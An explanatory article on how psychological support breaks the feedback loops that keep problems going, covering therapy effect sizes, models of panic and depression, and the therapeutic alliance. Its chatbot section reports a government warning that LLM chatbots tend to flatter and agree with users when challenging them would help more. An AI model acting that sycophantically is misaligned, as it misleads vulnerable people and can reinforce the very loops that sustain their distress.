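# Psychological support and whether software can give it: how helpers break harmful feedback loops

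## What psychological support is and how its effects are measured

Psychological support is help with distress, or with the thoughts, feelings and habits that keep distress going. It ranges from a friend's sympathy to a course of treatment with a clinician. Much of it works by interrupting a feedback loop, a cycle in which a person's response to a problem makes the problem persist or grow. For example, someone who fears crowds may stay at home, which keeps the fear from fading. Chatbots now offer this kind of help too. Researchers mostly test whether they work with methods first developed for studying human therapists.

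### From sympathy to treatment

Friends, relatives and colleagues give everyday emotional support when they listen, sympathise, distract or help with practical tasks, without setting a goal beforehand or following a method. Counselling is more formal. The client meets a trained counsellor at set times, often for a limited number of weeks and about a particular difficulty such as a bereavement or a divorce, and the client mostly chooses what they discuss. Counselling overlaps with psychotherapy, and professions and countries distinguish the two differently.

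*Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of psychotherapy as the use of psychological principles to help people change their behaviour, thoughts or emotions in ways they want. *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter minimum. The therapist must hold at least a master's degree, and the treatment must meet two of four conditions: professionals generally recognise it as psychotherapy, its description refers to a psychological mechanism, it follows a manual, or it contains an active component from the psychological literature. Software can't meet the degree requirement, so it doesn't count as psychotherapy under the second definition, whether or not it helps its users.

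Plain listening can also be a treatment. In nondirective supportive therapy, which grew out of the work of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the therapist offers empathy, positive regard and discussion but doesn't teach specific techniques. Researchers often use it as a comparison for a treatment they are more interested in. Harrer and colleagues note that it relieves depression itself, though usually less than the treatments it is compared with.

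Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a family of structured treatments that change the thoughts and actions that keep a problem going. Suppose a woman has stopped seeing her friends since she lost her job. In the first session or two, the therapist asks about the problem, has her fill in a symptom questionnaire, agrees goals with her and sketches the cycle she seems to be caught in. She then keeps a diary of what she does and how she feels. They use the diary to plan activities that used to give her pleasure or a sense of purpose (behavioural activation). Later they work on her thoughts. If she expects her friends to look down on her, she writes down the prediction, weighs the evidence for it, and rings one friend to see what happens. For an anxiety problem, treatment would usually centre on exposure, which means deliberately facing the feared situation without escaping it. Each session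 starts with a review of the homework and ends with a new task, and in the last sessions they write a plan for setbacks.

A course of therapy often lasts 6 to 24 sessions, according to *Does psychotherapy work?*, a summary for patients from Metapsy, an international project that keeps open databases of therapy trials. The courses tested in trials are at the short end of that range. Harrer and colleagues found an average of about 9 sessions in trials for depression and 12 in trials for generalised anxiety, a disorder in which people worry about many parts of their lives.

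### Symptom scales

Researchers measure how depressed people are by asking them about their symptoms, because no blood test shows it. The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death or self-harm. The person rates each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Clinicians usually read 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions, a maximum of 21, and thresholds at 5, 10 and 15. Neither score is a diagnosis, since grief, a physical illness or a bad fortnight can raise either one.

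Researchers turn scores into outcomes in two common ways. A *response* is usually a fall of at least 50% from the person's starting score. *Remission* is a score low enough that few symptoms remain, which is much harder to reach. *Costs and Outcomes of a Therapist-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that 31% of patients with depression responded and 12% reached remission. A claim that a tool "worked" for some share of its users is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the developer counted.

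### Control groups

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later whatever they did. A fall in symptom scores after treatment is therefore weak evidence that the treatment worked. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to the treatment or to a control group, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. They then compare the two groups' scores at the end.

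The measured effect of a treatment depends heavily on what the control group gets. With a waitlist control, people receive the treatment only after the trial ends. With care as usual, they continue to get whatever their doctor or local service provides. An active control gives them some other help or attention during the trial, which lets researchers separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of receiving attention.

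Active controls can also be too weak for a fair comparison. Flückiger and colleagues describe "intent-to-fail" conditions, which are designed to do worse than the treatment being tested. Examples include a discussion group whose leaders were told not to teach skills, and a nondirective therapy in which the therapist could not give advice or suggest ways to cope.

### Effect size

Trials use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size. They take the difference between the two groups' average scores at the end of the trial and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

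Suppose that 100 people with PHQ-9 scores averaging 15 enter an invented trial, and chance sends 50 to therapy and 50 to a waitlist. After ten weeks the therapy group averages 9 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the waitlist group averages 12 with a standard deviation of 5.2. For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared values:

√((4.8² + 5.2²) / 2) ≈ 5.0

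The effect size is then

d = (12 − 9) / 5.0 = 0.6

Small trials slightly exaggerate d, and Hedges' g corrects for this. Here g is 0.595, almost the same as d, but with ten people in each group it would be 0.57.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.6 means the average person in the therapy group ends up better off than about 73% of the waitlist group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Flückiger and colleagues cite a threshold of about 0.25 for an effect that matters clinically in anxiety and mood disorders, but concede that it is somewhat arbitrary.

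In the same invented trial, dividing the therapy group's full 6-point improvement by the standard deviation of 5 gives 1.2, twice the true effect size. A company that reports only how much its users improved makes the same mistake, because it counts gains they would have made anyway, like the waitlist group's 3 points. Effect size also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the participants had had very similar scores, so that the standard deviation was 3, the same 3-point advantage would have given an effect size of 1.0.

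### How much therapy helps

Pim Cuijpers, the Dutch psychologist who directs Metapsy, and his colleagues produced the latest large estimate of psychotherapy's effect on depression. *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 387 randomised trials with 47,315 participants in a meta-analysis. The average effect was g = 0.77, close to "large".

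That figure is probably too high. It fell to 0.58 when the team kept only the comparisons with a low risk of bias. Trials with disappointing results also tend to stay unpublished, and three statistical corrections for this gave 0.38, 0.45 and 0.65. It is therefore safer to call the effect moderate. Results also varied a lot from trial to trial. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should usually fall, ran from −0.44 to 1.98, so therapy may do nothing or even harm in some settings.

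In the therapy groups, 39% of people responded, compared with 19% in the control groups, counting everyone who dropped out as a non-responder. So of 100 people who start therapy for depression, about 19 would have halved their symptoms anyway, about 20 more do so because of the therapy, and 61 do not. Many of those 61 improve later. According to Metapsy's information for patients, most people who receive treatment eventually improve, though often not after the first attempt.

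Two exclusions matter when applying these numbers to software. Cuijpers and colleagues left out self-help without human contact, because earlier work had found it significantly less effective. They also left out children and adolescents, for whom therapy is less effective. In *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, 39% of young people responded with therapy and 24% in control groups, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 20 for adults. In the trials with a low risk of bias, only 28% of young people responded with therapy, although that figure comes from few trials.

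The effect sizes for anxiety look bigger. The effect sizes in the table, and the share of trials that used a waitlist, come from Harrer and colleagues, who pooled 1,029 trials across twelve mental health problems. The response rates come from a slightly older analysis of 441 trials by the Cuijpers group, as summarised in The Mental Elf's *Just how good are different psychotherapies for common mental health problems?*. That summary also gives the number needed to treat, which is how many people must have therapy for one more to respond than would have without it. Dividing 1 by this number gives the approximate gap in response rates between therapy and control. Subtracting that gap from the therapy response rate gives the rough estimate of the control response rate in the last column.

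| Problem | Effect size (g) | Trials with a waitlist | Response with therapy | Number needed to treat | Response without therapy (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.73 | 34% | 42% | 4.8 | 21% |
| Panic disorder | 0.83 | 64% | 38% | 5.0 | 18% |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.86 | 71% | 36% | 5.2 | 17% |
| Social anxiety | 0.95 | 84% | 32% | 4.8 | 11% |
| Specific phobia | 1.25 | 81% | 32% | 4.6 | 10% |

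The effect sizes rise down the table while the response rates fall. An effect size measures how much better the treated group does than the control group, and people with phobias seem to improve little while they wait. Most anxiety trials also used waitlists as controls, which make a treatment look more effective, perhaps because people who expect help soon put off trying anything else. In the depression trials, Cuijpers and colleagues found effects about 0.32 larger against a waitlist than against care as usual, after allowing for other differences between the trials. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), which covers 375 trials of CBT, shows the same pattern across disorders, with effects above 0.94 against waitlists and between 0.22 and 1.13 against care as usual. In every row of the table, roughly one person in five responds because of the therapy, so the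 larger effect sizes for phobias don't mean that therapy works far better for them than for depression.

CBT has by far the most trials behind it, but Harrer and colleagues found no strong sign that it works better than other therapies.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

A rule-based chatbot selects its replies from text that people wrote in advance, so its developers can check every sentence before a user sees it, but it responds poorly to anything they did not foresee. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that generates a new reply to each message. It can discuss almost anything, but nobody checks its replies beforehand. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026, warns that such products tend towards sycophancy, meaning that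 they agree with users and flatter them when challenging them would help more. A purpose-built chatbot is designed for mental health support, for instance to teach breathing exercises or to help between appointments. It may use rules, an LLM or both. Developers say that they train the LLM versions on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise a designation that speeds up the agency's review but does not guarantee approval.

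Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. Goulding (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults*, reports the same proportion from a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* and adds that most of these young people had never told anyone. Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* describes an earlier survey of the same age group, in which 13.1% had used chatbots for this purpose and 65% of those users asked for advice monthly. Use is probably growing fast, though two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

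Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, 24% of whom had used LLMs for mental health purposes. In a separate survey of people who said they had mental health problems, the figure was 49%. About half of American adults use chatbots for any purpose, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). None of these figures separate people who once asked a chatbot about exam nerves from people who confide in one every night.

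The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) says people use chatbots for support because of low cost, easy access, loneliness and a shortage of clinicians, many of whom do not accept insurance. This explanation comes from a professional body rather than a count of users' own answers, but it fits what Open Minds reports about young people, who see a chatbot as something cheap and immediate to try when they feel sad, angry or nervous.

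Of those young users, 92.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. But Yam (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center, in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. Neither survey had a control group. High ratings are also weak evidence that the advice helped, because users can rate a reply highly for bringing quick relief even if it strengthens the loop that brought them back.

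## Finding the loop that keeps a problem going

Before helpers can interrupt a feedback loop, they have to identify it. Clinicians usually start from a maintenance model, a general account of how one kind of problem keeps itself going, and then check how well it fits the person they are treating. Four of the best-known models deal with panic, phobias, depression and rumination, which is repetitive thinking about distress that doesn't lead to action.

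### Panic and phobias

A panic attack is a sudden surge of fear with strong bodily symptoms. In *A cognitive approach to panic* (1986), the British psychologist David Clark traced attacks to people mistaking a harmless bodily sensation for a sign of catastrophe. For example, someone notices that their heart is beating fast and thinks they are having a heart attack. The thought frightens them, the fear makes their heart beat faster, and the faster heartbeat seems to confirm the thought. A few repetitions of this loop can produce a full attack. According to The Open University's account of the cycle, the trigger can also lie outside the body, such as finding a shop very crowded.

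The belief that panic sensations signal a heart attack can persist after fifty panic attacks and no heart attack. In *Cognition-behaviour links in the persistence of panic*, Salkovskis, Clark and Gelder argue that this is partly because of what people do to protect themselves. They avoid places where they have panicked, leave early, or take small precautions on the spot (safety behaviours). Someone who sits down whenever their heart races can conclude that sitting down saved them. Among 147 panic patients, fears and safety behaviours were linked in the way the theory predicts. A helper therefore tries to break the link between the sensation and the catastrophic interpretation, usually by persuading the person to drop the precautions and see what happens.

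Not everyone agrees that the thought causes the attack. *Catastrophic misinterpretation of bodily sensations and external events in panic disorder* describes a rival alarm theory, in which fear sometimes occurs without any threat. After several such false alarms, the person learns to fear the sensations themselves, and the catastrophic thoughts are a by-product. In *Misinterpretation of body sensations in panic disorder*, Clark, Salkovskis and colleagues found that panic patients believed alarming explanations of ambiguous sensations more than people with other anxiety disorders did. This fits both Clark's model and the alarm theory, because such beliefs would be more common in people who panic whether they were a cause of panic or a by-product. According to *The Weight of Cognitions in Panic*, as of 2013 nobody had directly tested whether the thoughts were enough to cause an attack.

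In the classic model of phobias, avoidance keeps the fear going. Mowrer (1947), in *On the dual nature of learning*, combined two kinds of learning. Suppose a dog bites a boy. He first learns to associate dogs with pain, so the sight of one frightens him. He then learns that crossing the road when he sees a dog relieves his fear, which makes him more likely to cross again. Avoidance also keeps him from finding out that most dogs are harmless. The helper tries to reduce the avoidance, usually through exposure.

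Mowrer's theory has only partly held up. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which dogs learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that came before a shock. The experimenters then played the buzzer many times without shocks, which normally removes the fear, but the dogs kept jumping. The theory also implies that leaving an exposure session while still afraid should strengthen avoidance, yet patients who did so improved about as much as those who stayed until they felt calm. People can also learn a fear by watching someone else or hearing a warning, without being hurt themselves. Avoidance can evidently continue with little fear behind it, so a helper should ask what someone has stopped doing as well as what frightens them.

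### Depression and rumination

In *A Behavioral Approach to Depression* (1985), a reprint of work from the 1970s, the American psychologist Peter Lewinsohn proposes that people become depressed when too little of what they do leads to anything good. This makes them feel low and tired and gives them less reason to act, so they do less and receive even fewer rewards. Simply Psychology's *Theories of Depression* adds that friends' sympathy may become the main reward left, which encourages complaining and withdrawal until the friends drift away.

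The reward has to follow from the person's own actions. Lewinsohn noted that giving things to depressed people doesn't relieve their depression, and he predicted trouble even for a retired person whose money arrives whatever they do. In behavioural activation, a helper tries to break the link between low mood and inactivity by planning activities for the person to do before they feel like doing them.

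Lewinsohn and a colleague asked 30 people, ten of whom were depressed, to record their mood and their pleasant activities every day for 30 days. Across the group, mood was better on days with more activities, but 10 of the 30 people showed no reliable relationship. For the other 20, the link could run in either direction, since people do more when they feel well. A helper therefore can't assume that more pleasant activities will cheer up a particular person.

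In *Responses to depression and their effects on the duration of depressive episodes* (1991), the American psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed that rumination prolongs low mood. A person who ruminates keeps asking what is wrong with them, or worries that they won't have the energy for work tomorrow. Low mood makes their thinking more negative, and rumination gets in the way of acting and solving problems, so both the problems and the low mood persist. A helper tries to break the link between feeling low and dwelling on it. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) recommend using pleasant or neutral distraction to lift the mood first, then turning to problem solving.

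The evidence for this model is mixed on whether rumination keeps depression going. Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues had 79 people keep daily records for 30 days. The more people ruminated, the longer their low moods lasted, even after the researchers accounted for how bad the mood was at the start. But in a later study of depressive disorders, Nolen-Hoeksema found that rumination predicted new episodes but, once she accounted for people's initial symptoms, not how long the disorder lasted, so rumination may do more to bring on depression than to prolong it.

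### Drawing the cycle from one episode

A helper can fit a model to a person by asking about the trigger, thought, feeling, action and consequence in one recent episode. Asking about a specific episode works better than asking a question such as "Why do you panic?", which prompts the person to offer a theory. The self-help publisher Overcoming tells readers to map their most recent or most vivid panic attack, and to ask themselves which symptoms they noticed and what they thought was the worst thing happening to them.

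*Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* (Burger, van der Veen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical patient who panics in a cinema. The table presents her case as questions and answers, with invented wording.

| Question | Answer | Part of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Where were you, and what did you notice first? | I was in the cinema and my heart started racing. | Trigger |
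| What did you think was happening? | That I was having a heart attack and no doctor would reach me in time. | Thought |
| How did you feel? | Panicky. | Feeling |
| What did you do? | I got up and left. | Action |
| What happened straight afterwards? | The fear went down. | Immediate consequence |
| What has happened since then? | I go out less, I've had problems at work, and a racing heart scares me more than it used to. | Later consequence |

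The helper can then draw it:

racing heart → "I'm having a heart attack" → panic → leaving → relief, but no chance to learn that the heart was fine → the next racing heart seems more dangerous

She is least likely to mention the last arrow, because to her, leaving was the solution. A helper can bring it out by asking what would have happened if she had stayed. If she says she would have died, that is a prediction she has never tested. Going through a second episode also helps. If she once panicked at home, had nowhere to go and was fine ten minutes later, the helper should ask what she concluded from that, and perhaps redraw the cycle.

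A rule-based chatbot can ask these questions from a script, and an LLM can turn the answers into a draft. Either should present the result as a guess for the user to correct, because even experienced clinicians' drawings are uncertain. Burger and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' accounts of their patients differed greatly from the patterns that statistical software found in the patients' repeated symptom reports.

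Burger and colleagues also turned the cinema case into equations and simulated it. With no treatment, leaving brought short-term relief while the catastrophic thought grew more convincing. When they set avoidance to zero, as in exposure, panic rose sharply and then faded. When they strengthened a harmless explanation ("I simply had too much coffee"), panic fell, but the simulated patient stopped avoiding only once the explanation was believable enough. They had adjusted the numbers by hand until she behaved as they expected, so the results follow from their drawing and are not evidence about real patients. The simulation also wrongly kept her panic high without treatment, whereas real attacks usually pass quickly.

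### A toy model

A much simpler equation shows why a loop can matter more than the stress that feeds it. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't correspond to any symptom scale:

distress tomorrow = g × distress today + s

Here s is the stress each day adds, and g is the share of today's distress that the person's own responses carry into tomorrow. g is higher for someone who lies awake ruminating than for someone who rings a friend and goes to bed.

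If distress settles at a steady level D, it is the same today and tomorrow, so D = gD + s, which gives D = s / (1 − g). With s = 2 and g = 0.8, distress settles at 10. If a helper lowers g to 0.6, distress falls from 10 to 8 the next day, then to 6.8 and 6.1, and settles at 5. It has halved even though the person's life is as stressful as before. Halving the stress instead would also have brought distress down to 5.

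The last column of the table shows how much of the extra distress from a single bad day remains a week later.

| g | Distress settles at (s = 2) | Left from one bad day after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 48% |
| 1.1 | never settles | 195% |

At g = 1, distress rises by 2 every day. Above 1, it rises faster and faster, roughly as it does in the middle of a panic attack. *Assessing vulnerability to panic* (Bui, Robinaugh and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes the theory of panic as a positive feedback loop between bodily sensations and perceived threat.

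The model leaves out a great deal. It has no upper limit, so distress with g above 1 grows forever, while real panic subsides. It keeps g fixed, although a tired or frightened person may respond worse than a rested one. It treats stress as independent of what the person does, but the cinema patient's avoidance caused her new problems at work. The most misleading simplification for a helper is that lowering g brings relief the next day. In the simulation by Burger and colleagues, exposure made panic worse before reducing it, so a tool that judged the treatment by the first few days would have stopped the treatment.

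### Why the original cause may matter less

The event that started a problem may have ended long ago. A first panic attack usually comes during a stressful time, according to *Biological and cognitive theories explaining panic disorder*, but after that a racing heart from any cause, such as climbing stairs, can start the cycle. *A Call for Complexity in the Study of Social Anxiety Disorder* (Heeren and McNally, 2016) gives rejection by other children as an example of a cause that starts social anxiety, and a habit of watching for signs of threat as an example of one that maintains it.

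The woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job might find a new job within three months and still be lonely a year later. By then her friends have stopped inviting her, and she still expects them to look down on her. In the toy model with g at 0.9, the effect of a single shock would almost disappear within a year. If she is still just as distressed, either something is adding new stress or the shock has changed how she responds, for example because she has learned to stay at home.

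A helper can therefore often start with less history than people expect to give. Knowing exactly why she lost the job would add little to a plan for ringing one friend. A person's past may still explain why a belief seems so plausible to them. Someone who fears heart attacks, for example, may have seen their father die of one. That person also needs a medical check before anyone treats the fear as a misinterpretation.

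But a recent episode can also mislead, because some things that accompany a problem don't keep it going. Barnett and Gotlib warn that distorted thinking and strained relationships, which many theorists have treated as causes of depression, may be symptoms that begin with the episode. If so, changing them might do little to relieve the depression.

### When the cause is outside the person

Avoidance is sensible when the danger is real. As Krypotos and colleagues point out, people rightly stay out of buildings after a major earthquake. Suppose a woman hears her violent partner's key in the door, thinks he will hit her, feels afraid and keeps quiet, and the evening passes without violence. Her cycle has the same parts as the one from the cinema, with a trigger, a frightening thought, an action and relief. But her thought may be accurate, and encouraging her to test it could get her hurt. The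 questions in the cinema table don't cover this, so a helper has to ask separately whether the feared thing has happened before and could happen again.

Poverty limits what a helper can expect from a plan. In Lewinsohn's theory, the rewards people receive depend partly on their skills, what they enjoy, and what is available around them. Someone who works two jobs and can't pay the rent has few pleasant activities to schedule. In the toy model, a person with s = 8 and a fairly healthy g of 0.6 settles at a distress level of 20, twice that of someone with s = 2 and g = 0.8. Even with g at zero, their distress would stay at 8. Debt advice or safer housing lowers s directly. A tool designed only to address thoughts may treat an accurate account of someone's finances as pessimism.

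Loops can still form on top of a real hardship. *Evaluation of SHAPE cognitive therapy coaching for PTSD and depression symptoms* followed healthcare workers whose jobs repeatedly exposed them to trauma. Those who came to hold fewer beliefs such as "I have permanently changed for the worse", and who pushed away unwanted memories less, had larger improvements in post-traumatic stress symptoms. This is a correlation, and the improvement may have changed the beliefs. But it suggests that a helper can look for a loop while the stress continues.

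### Whether therapy works by changing the link

If a loop keeps depression going, changing one of its links in therapy should relieve the depression. Researchers test this with mediation analysis. For rumination, they check whether people in the therapy group ruminate less than people in the control group, and whether that difference statistically accounts for some of the difference in depression between the groups.

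*Mechanisms of change in psychotherapy for depression* (Lemmens, Müller and colleagues, 2016) covers 35 such studies, which tested 39 possible mechanisms. Roughly half of the studies of a given mechanism supported it. Rumination had support in four of five studies, changes in behaviour (the link in Lewinsohn's model) in three of six, and the alliance between client and therapist in one of three.

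Even the positive results often explain only part of the benefit. *Mediated effect of cognitive behavioural therapy on depression outcomes* (Odondi, Lewis and colleagues, 2013) estimated that changes in unhelpful attitudes, measured after six months, accounted for 24% of CBT's effect on depression at twelve months, and that greater awareness of one's own thoughts accounted for 28%. Each came to about one point on a common depression questionnaire. In *Examining Trauma Cognitions as a Mechanism of the BRITE Intervention*, women with post-traumatic stress symptoms who also misused alcohol improved with treatment, but the expected explanation, changes in their beliefs about the trauma, did not account for the improvement.

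Much of this research can't show what causes what. Only 12 of the 35 studies in the review by Lemmens and colleagues measured both the supposed link and the symptoms more than twice during treatment, the minimum for seeing which changed first. The order can change the conclusion. In a trial of group CBT with 341 teenagers, depression lifted before negative thoughts decreased and pleasant activities increased, although all three improved as the theory predicts. *Sudden gains in internet cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports the opposite order, with negative thoughts about oneself changing before people's sudden improvements.

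Questionnaires can also overlap. *Effectiveness and mechanisms of Intensive Short-Term Dynamic Psychotherapy for treatment-resistant depression* initially found that reduced distress accounted for 54% of the treatment's effect on depression. But the distress measure included questions about depression, and the result disappeared when the researchers removed those questions.

The most convincing test would be an experiment that changes the supposed link and keeps the rest of the treatment the same, but none of the 35 studies did this. More broadly, *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* concludes that researchers have not yet validated any mechanism of change in psychotherapy, whether specific to one therapy or common to all.

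Loops are also hard to test with mediation analysis, which looks for a chain in which therapy changes a thought and the thought then changes the mood. In a loop, a better mood also changes the thoughts, so either may change first. If breaking any link weakens the whole loop, therapies with different targets should have similar results, and they mostly do. This only weakly supports the loop theory, because results would also be similar if all therapies worked mainly through features they share, such as empathy and hope.

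Trials show that therapy relieves depression, and that finding holds even if no one knows why therapy works. But because the reason is uncertain, a developer who reports that users ruminate less still has to measure their depression to show that it is improving. The uncertainty also affects how to help individual users. If someone has carried out the planned activities for several weeks and feels no better, the helper should consider that the drawing of the loop may be wrong before blaming the person's effort, and go over a recent episode with them.

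## Building a working relationship

A helper can draw a person's feedback loop correctly and still fail to help, because the person may not believe the drawing or may not trust the helper enough to try something frightening. Belief and trust depend partly on the alliance, which consists of the bond between helper and client and their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients with better alliances tend to improve more, but researchers disagree about why. The reason affects how much a developer should care whether users feel close to a chatbot.

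### What makes a relationship helpful

In 1957 Carl Rogers proposed six conditions that he thought were enough for a person to change. The client and therapist are in contact, and the client is anxious or vulnerable. The therapist is genuine (congruence), accepts the client without conditions (positive regard), and understands how things look from the client's side (empathy). Finally, the client has to notice at least some of that acceptance and understanding.

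Later research supports a weaker claim. Tschacher, Haken and Kyselo (2015), in *Alliance*, describe meta-analyses in which empathy, positive regard and congruence each predicted better outcomes, with effect sizes around 0.3. These qualities are therefore useful signs of a helpful relationship, but the findings don't show that they are sufficient or necessary for recovery.

Edward Bordin, another American psychologist, put more weight on the work that client and therapist do together. In 1979 he divided the alliance into goals, tasks and bond. For the woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job, the goal might be to have a social life again, and the tasks might be keeping a diary and ringing one friend. The bond is her trust in the therapist and her sense that he cares what happens to her. If she likes him very much but thinks the diary is pointless, the bond is strong but the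 agreement on tasks is weak.

Researchers usually measure all three with the Working Alliance Inventory. *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Wolf, van Oppen and colleagues, 2022) used the full version, which has 12 statements for each part. Clients rate statements such as "I feel my therapist appreciates me" from "never" to "always", and therapists fill in a matching form.

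### The first session and later repairs

In the first session the therapist asks the woman what she would like to be different, and puts her answer into his own words so that she can correct him. He then explains the loop he thinks she is in, suggests a first task, and asks what she doubts about it, because a polite client may agree to a plan she does not intend to carry out. Flückiger and colleagues advise therapists to fit the early work to the client's expectations and abilities, partly because a poor start makes people drop out.

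Suppose she comes back a week later without having rung anyone and says that he doesn't understand. It is better for him to say that he may have pushed too fast, and ask what happened when she picked up the phone, than to repeat why the call would help. She might reply that she owes this friend money. He had missed that, so they choose a different friend or start with a text message. Flückiger and colleagues note that such breaks in the alliance (ruptures), even hostile ones, are common, and that therapists can explore them without treating them as a disaster.

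Therapy has better outcomes when client and therapist repair ruptures in their relationship, according to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* (Lindqvist Bagge, Holmqvist and colleagues, 2024). This is weak evidence for any particular way of repairing them, since clients who are already improving may forgive more easily. The paper cites research suggesting that therapists can learn to agree on goals and tasks more easily than to form a bond.

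### How strongly the alliance predicts improvement

Flückiger and colleagues summarise the largest meta-analysis of how the alliance between therapist and client relates to the outcome of therapy. It covers 295 studies and more than 30,000 courses of therapy. Most of the studies measured the alliance once during therapy and the outcome at the end. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was r = .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299).

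Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with variation in the alliance:

0.278² ≈ 0.077, or about 8%

The other 92% of the variation in outcomes is associated with other factors, such as how ill people were at the start, what happened in their lives, and measurement error. A client whose alliance is one standard deviation above average should finish about 0.278 standard deviations better than average, which is 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if its scores have a standard deviation of 5. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of clients with above-average alliances have above-average outcomes, compared with 41% of the rest.

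Eight per cent sounds small, but therapy itself looks no bigger on this scale. A standard formula turns a correlation into an effect size:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.556 / 0.961 ≈ 0.58

The link between a good working relationship, or alliance, and better outcomes is as large as the effect of therapy for depression in trials with a low risk of bias. This comparison is too favorable to the alliance, though, because researchers can randomly assign people to therapy but not to a good relationship.

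### Whether the alliance causes the improvement

Getting better may make clients like their therapist more. Or people who get on easily with others may form better alliances and also recover faster. Either would produce a correlation between alliance and recovery even if the alliance had no effect.

Adjusting for what clients were like at the start makes little difference to the correlation. In 66 studies that reported it with and without the adjustment, it fell only from .25 to .22. But the adjustment covers only the characteristics that researchers measured.

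Within-patient studies compare each client with themselves. They test whether a client whose alliance was better than usual in one session has lower symptoms than usual at the next. Stable traits such as friendliness can't explain these changes within one person. An analysis of individual data from 17 such studies found that a better alliance predicted lower symptoms at the next session, and that lower symptoms predicted a better alliance. The alliance therefore seems to be part of a helpful feedback loop early in therapy, both following improvement and leading to more of it.

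In *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) accept that showing the working relationship improves before symptoms do is a step forward, but not that it proves one causes the other. An unmeasured factor could still improve both. For example, a new relationship outside therapy could make a client more hopeful and more trusting in the same week.

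Therapists who build better alliances on average also have somewhat better results. Lindqvist Bagge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which differences in alliance between therapists mattered more than differences among one therapist's clients. This suggests that therapists contribute something beyond having easy clients. The alliance itself may not be the reason, because a therapist who is good at agreeing on tasks with clients may also be good at choosing those tasks.

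Outcomes depend partly on who the therapist is. Bo, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, report that differences between therapists explain 5 to 9% of the variation in adults' outcomes, and cite a finding that recovery rates among the more effective therapists were almost twice those of the less effective ones. The evidence for teenagers is less consistent. A chatbot is in some ways like a single therapist with a million clients, so a weakness in it affects every user rather than one therapist's caseload.

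Lindqvist Bagge and colleagues describe three attempts to improve the alliance. In two of them, training therapists improved the alliance but not the clients' outcomes, although one of the two involved only five therapists. In the third, clients improved more when a supervisor helped the therapist concentrate on the alliance.

The alliance may also matter less in some treatments. Wolf and colleagues studied 208 people who had CBT or a related treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Patients whose therapists rated the alliance 10 points higher, on a scale from 36 to 180, had OCD scores only 1 point lower on a scale from 0 to 40. Agreement on goals and tasks predicted outcome. Two earlier studies of cognitive or behavioural treatments had also found this, but had not found that the bond predicted outcome.

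Lindqvist Bagge and colleagues conclude that the main causal path runs from alliance to outcome, but Cuijpers and colleagues think nobody has shown this. A good alliance probably does help, but how much of the 8% it causes is unknown. The training studies suggest that a better alliance score doesn't guarantee more recovery.

### The dispute over common factors

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that very different therapies seemed to do equally well, and suggested that they worked through what they had in common. Psychologists call the observation the Dodo bird verdict, after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who ends a race by declaring everyone a winner.

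The leading modern version is the contextual model of the American psychologists Bruce Wampold and Zac Imel. Client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. A real relationship with a caring person helps in itself, especially for someone who lacks one. A believable explanation of the problem, with a way to deal with it, creates hope. And the techniques get the client to do something healthy, such as seeing friends or thinking less harshly. On this view, another procedure should treat a phobia about as well as exposure does if the client believes in it and it leads to equally healthy actions, because exposure doesn't have to repair a specific fault behind the phobia.

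The model still needs techniques, because they give people something to believe in and do. Laska (2014) argues for common factors but explicitly says that therapists should keep using treatments that have done well in trials.

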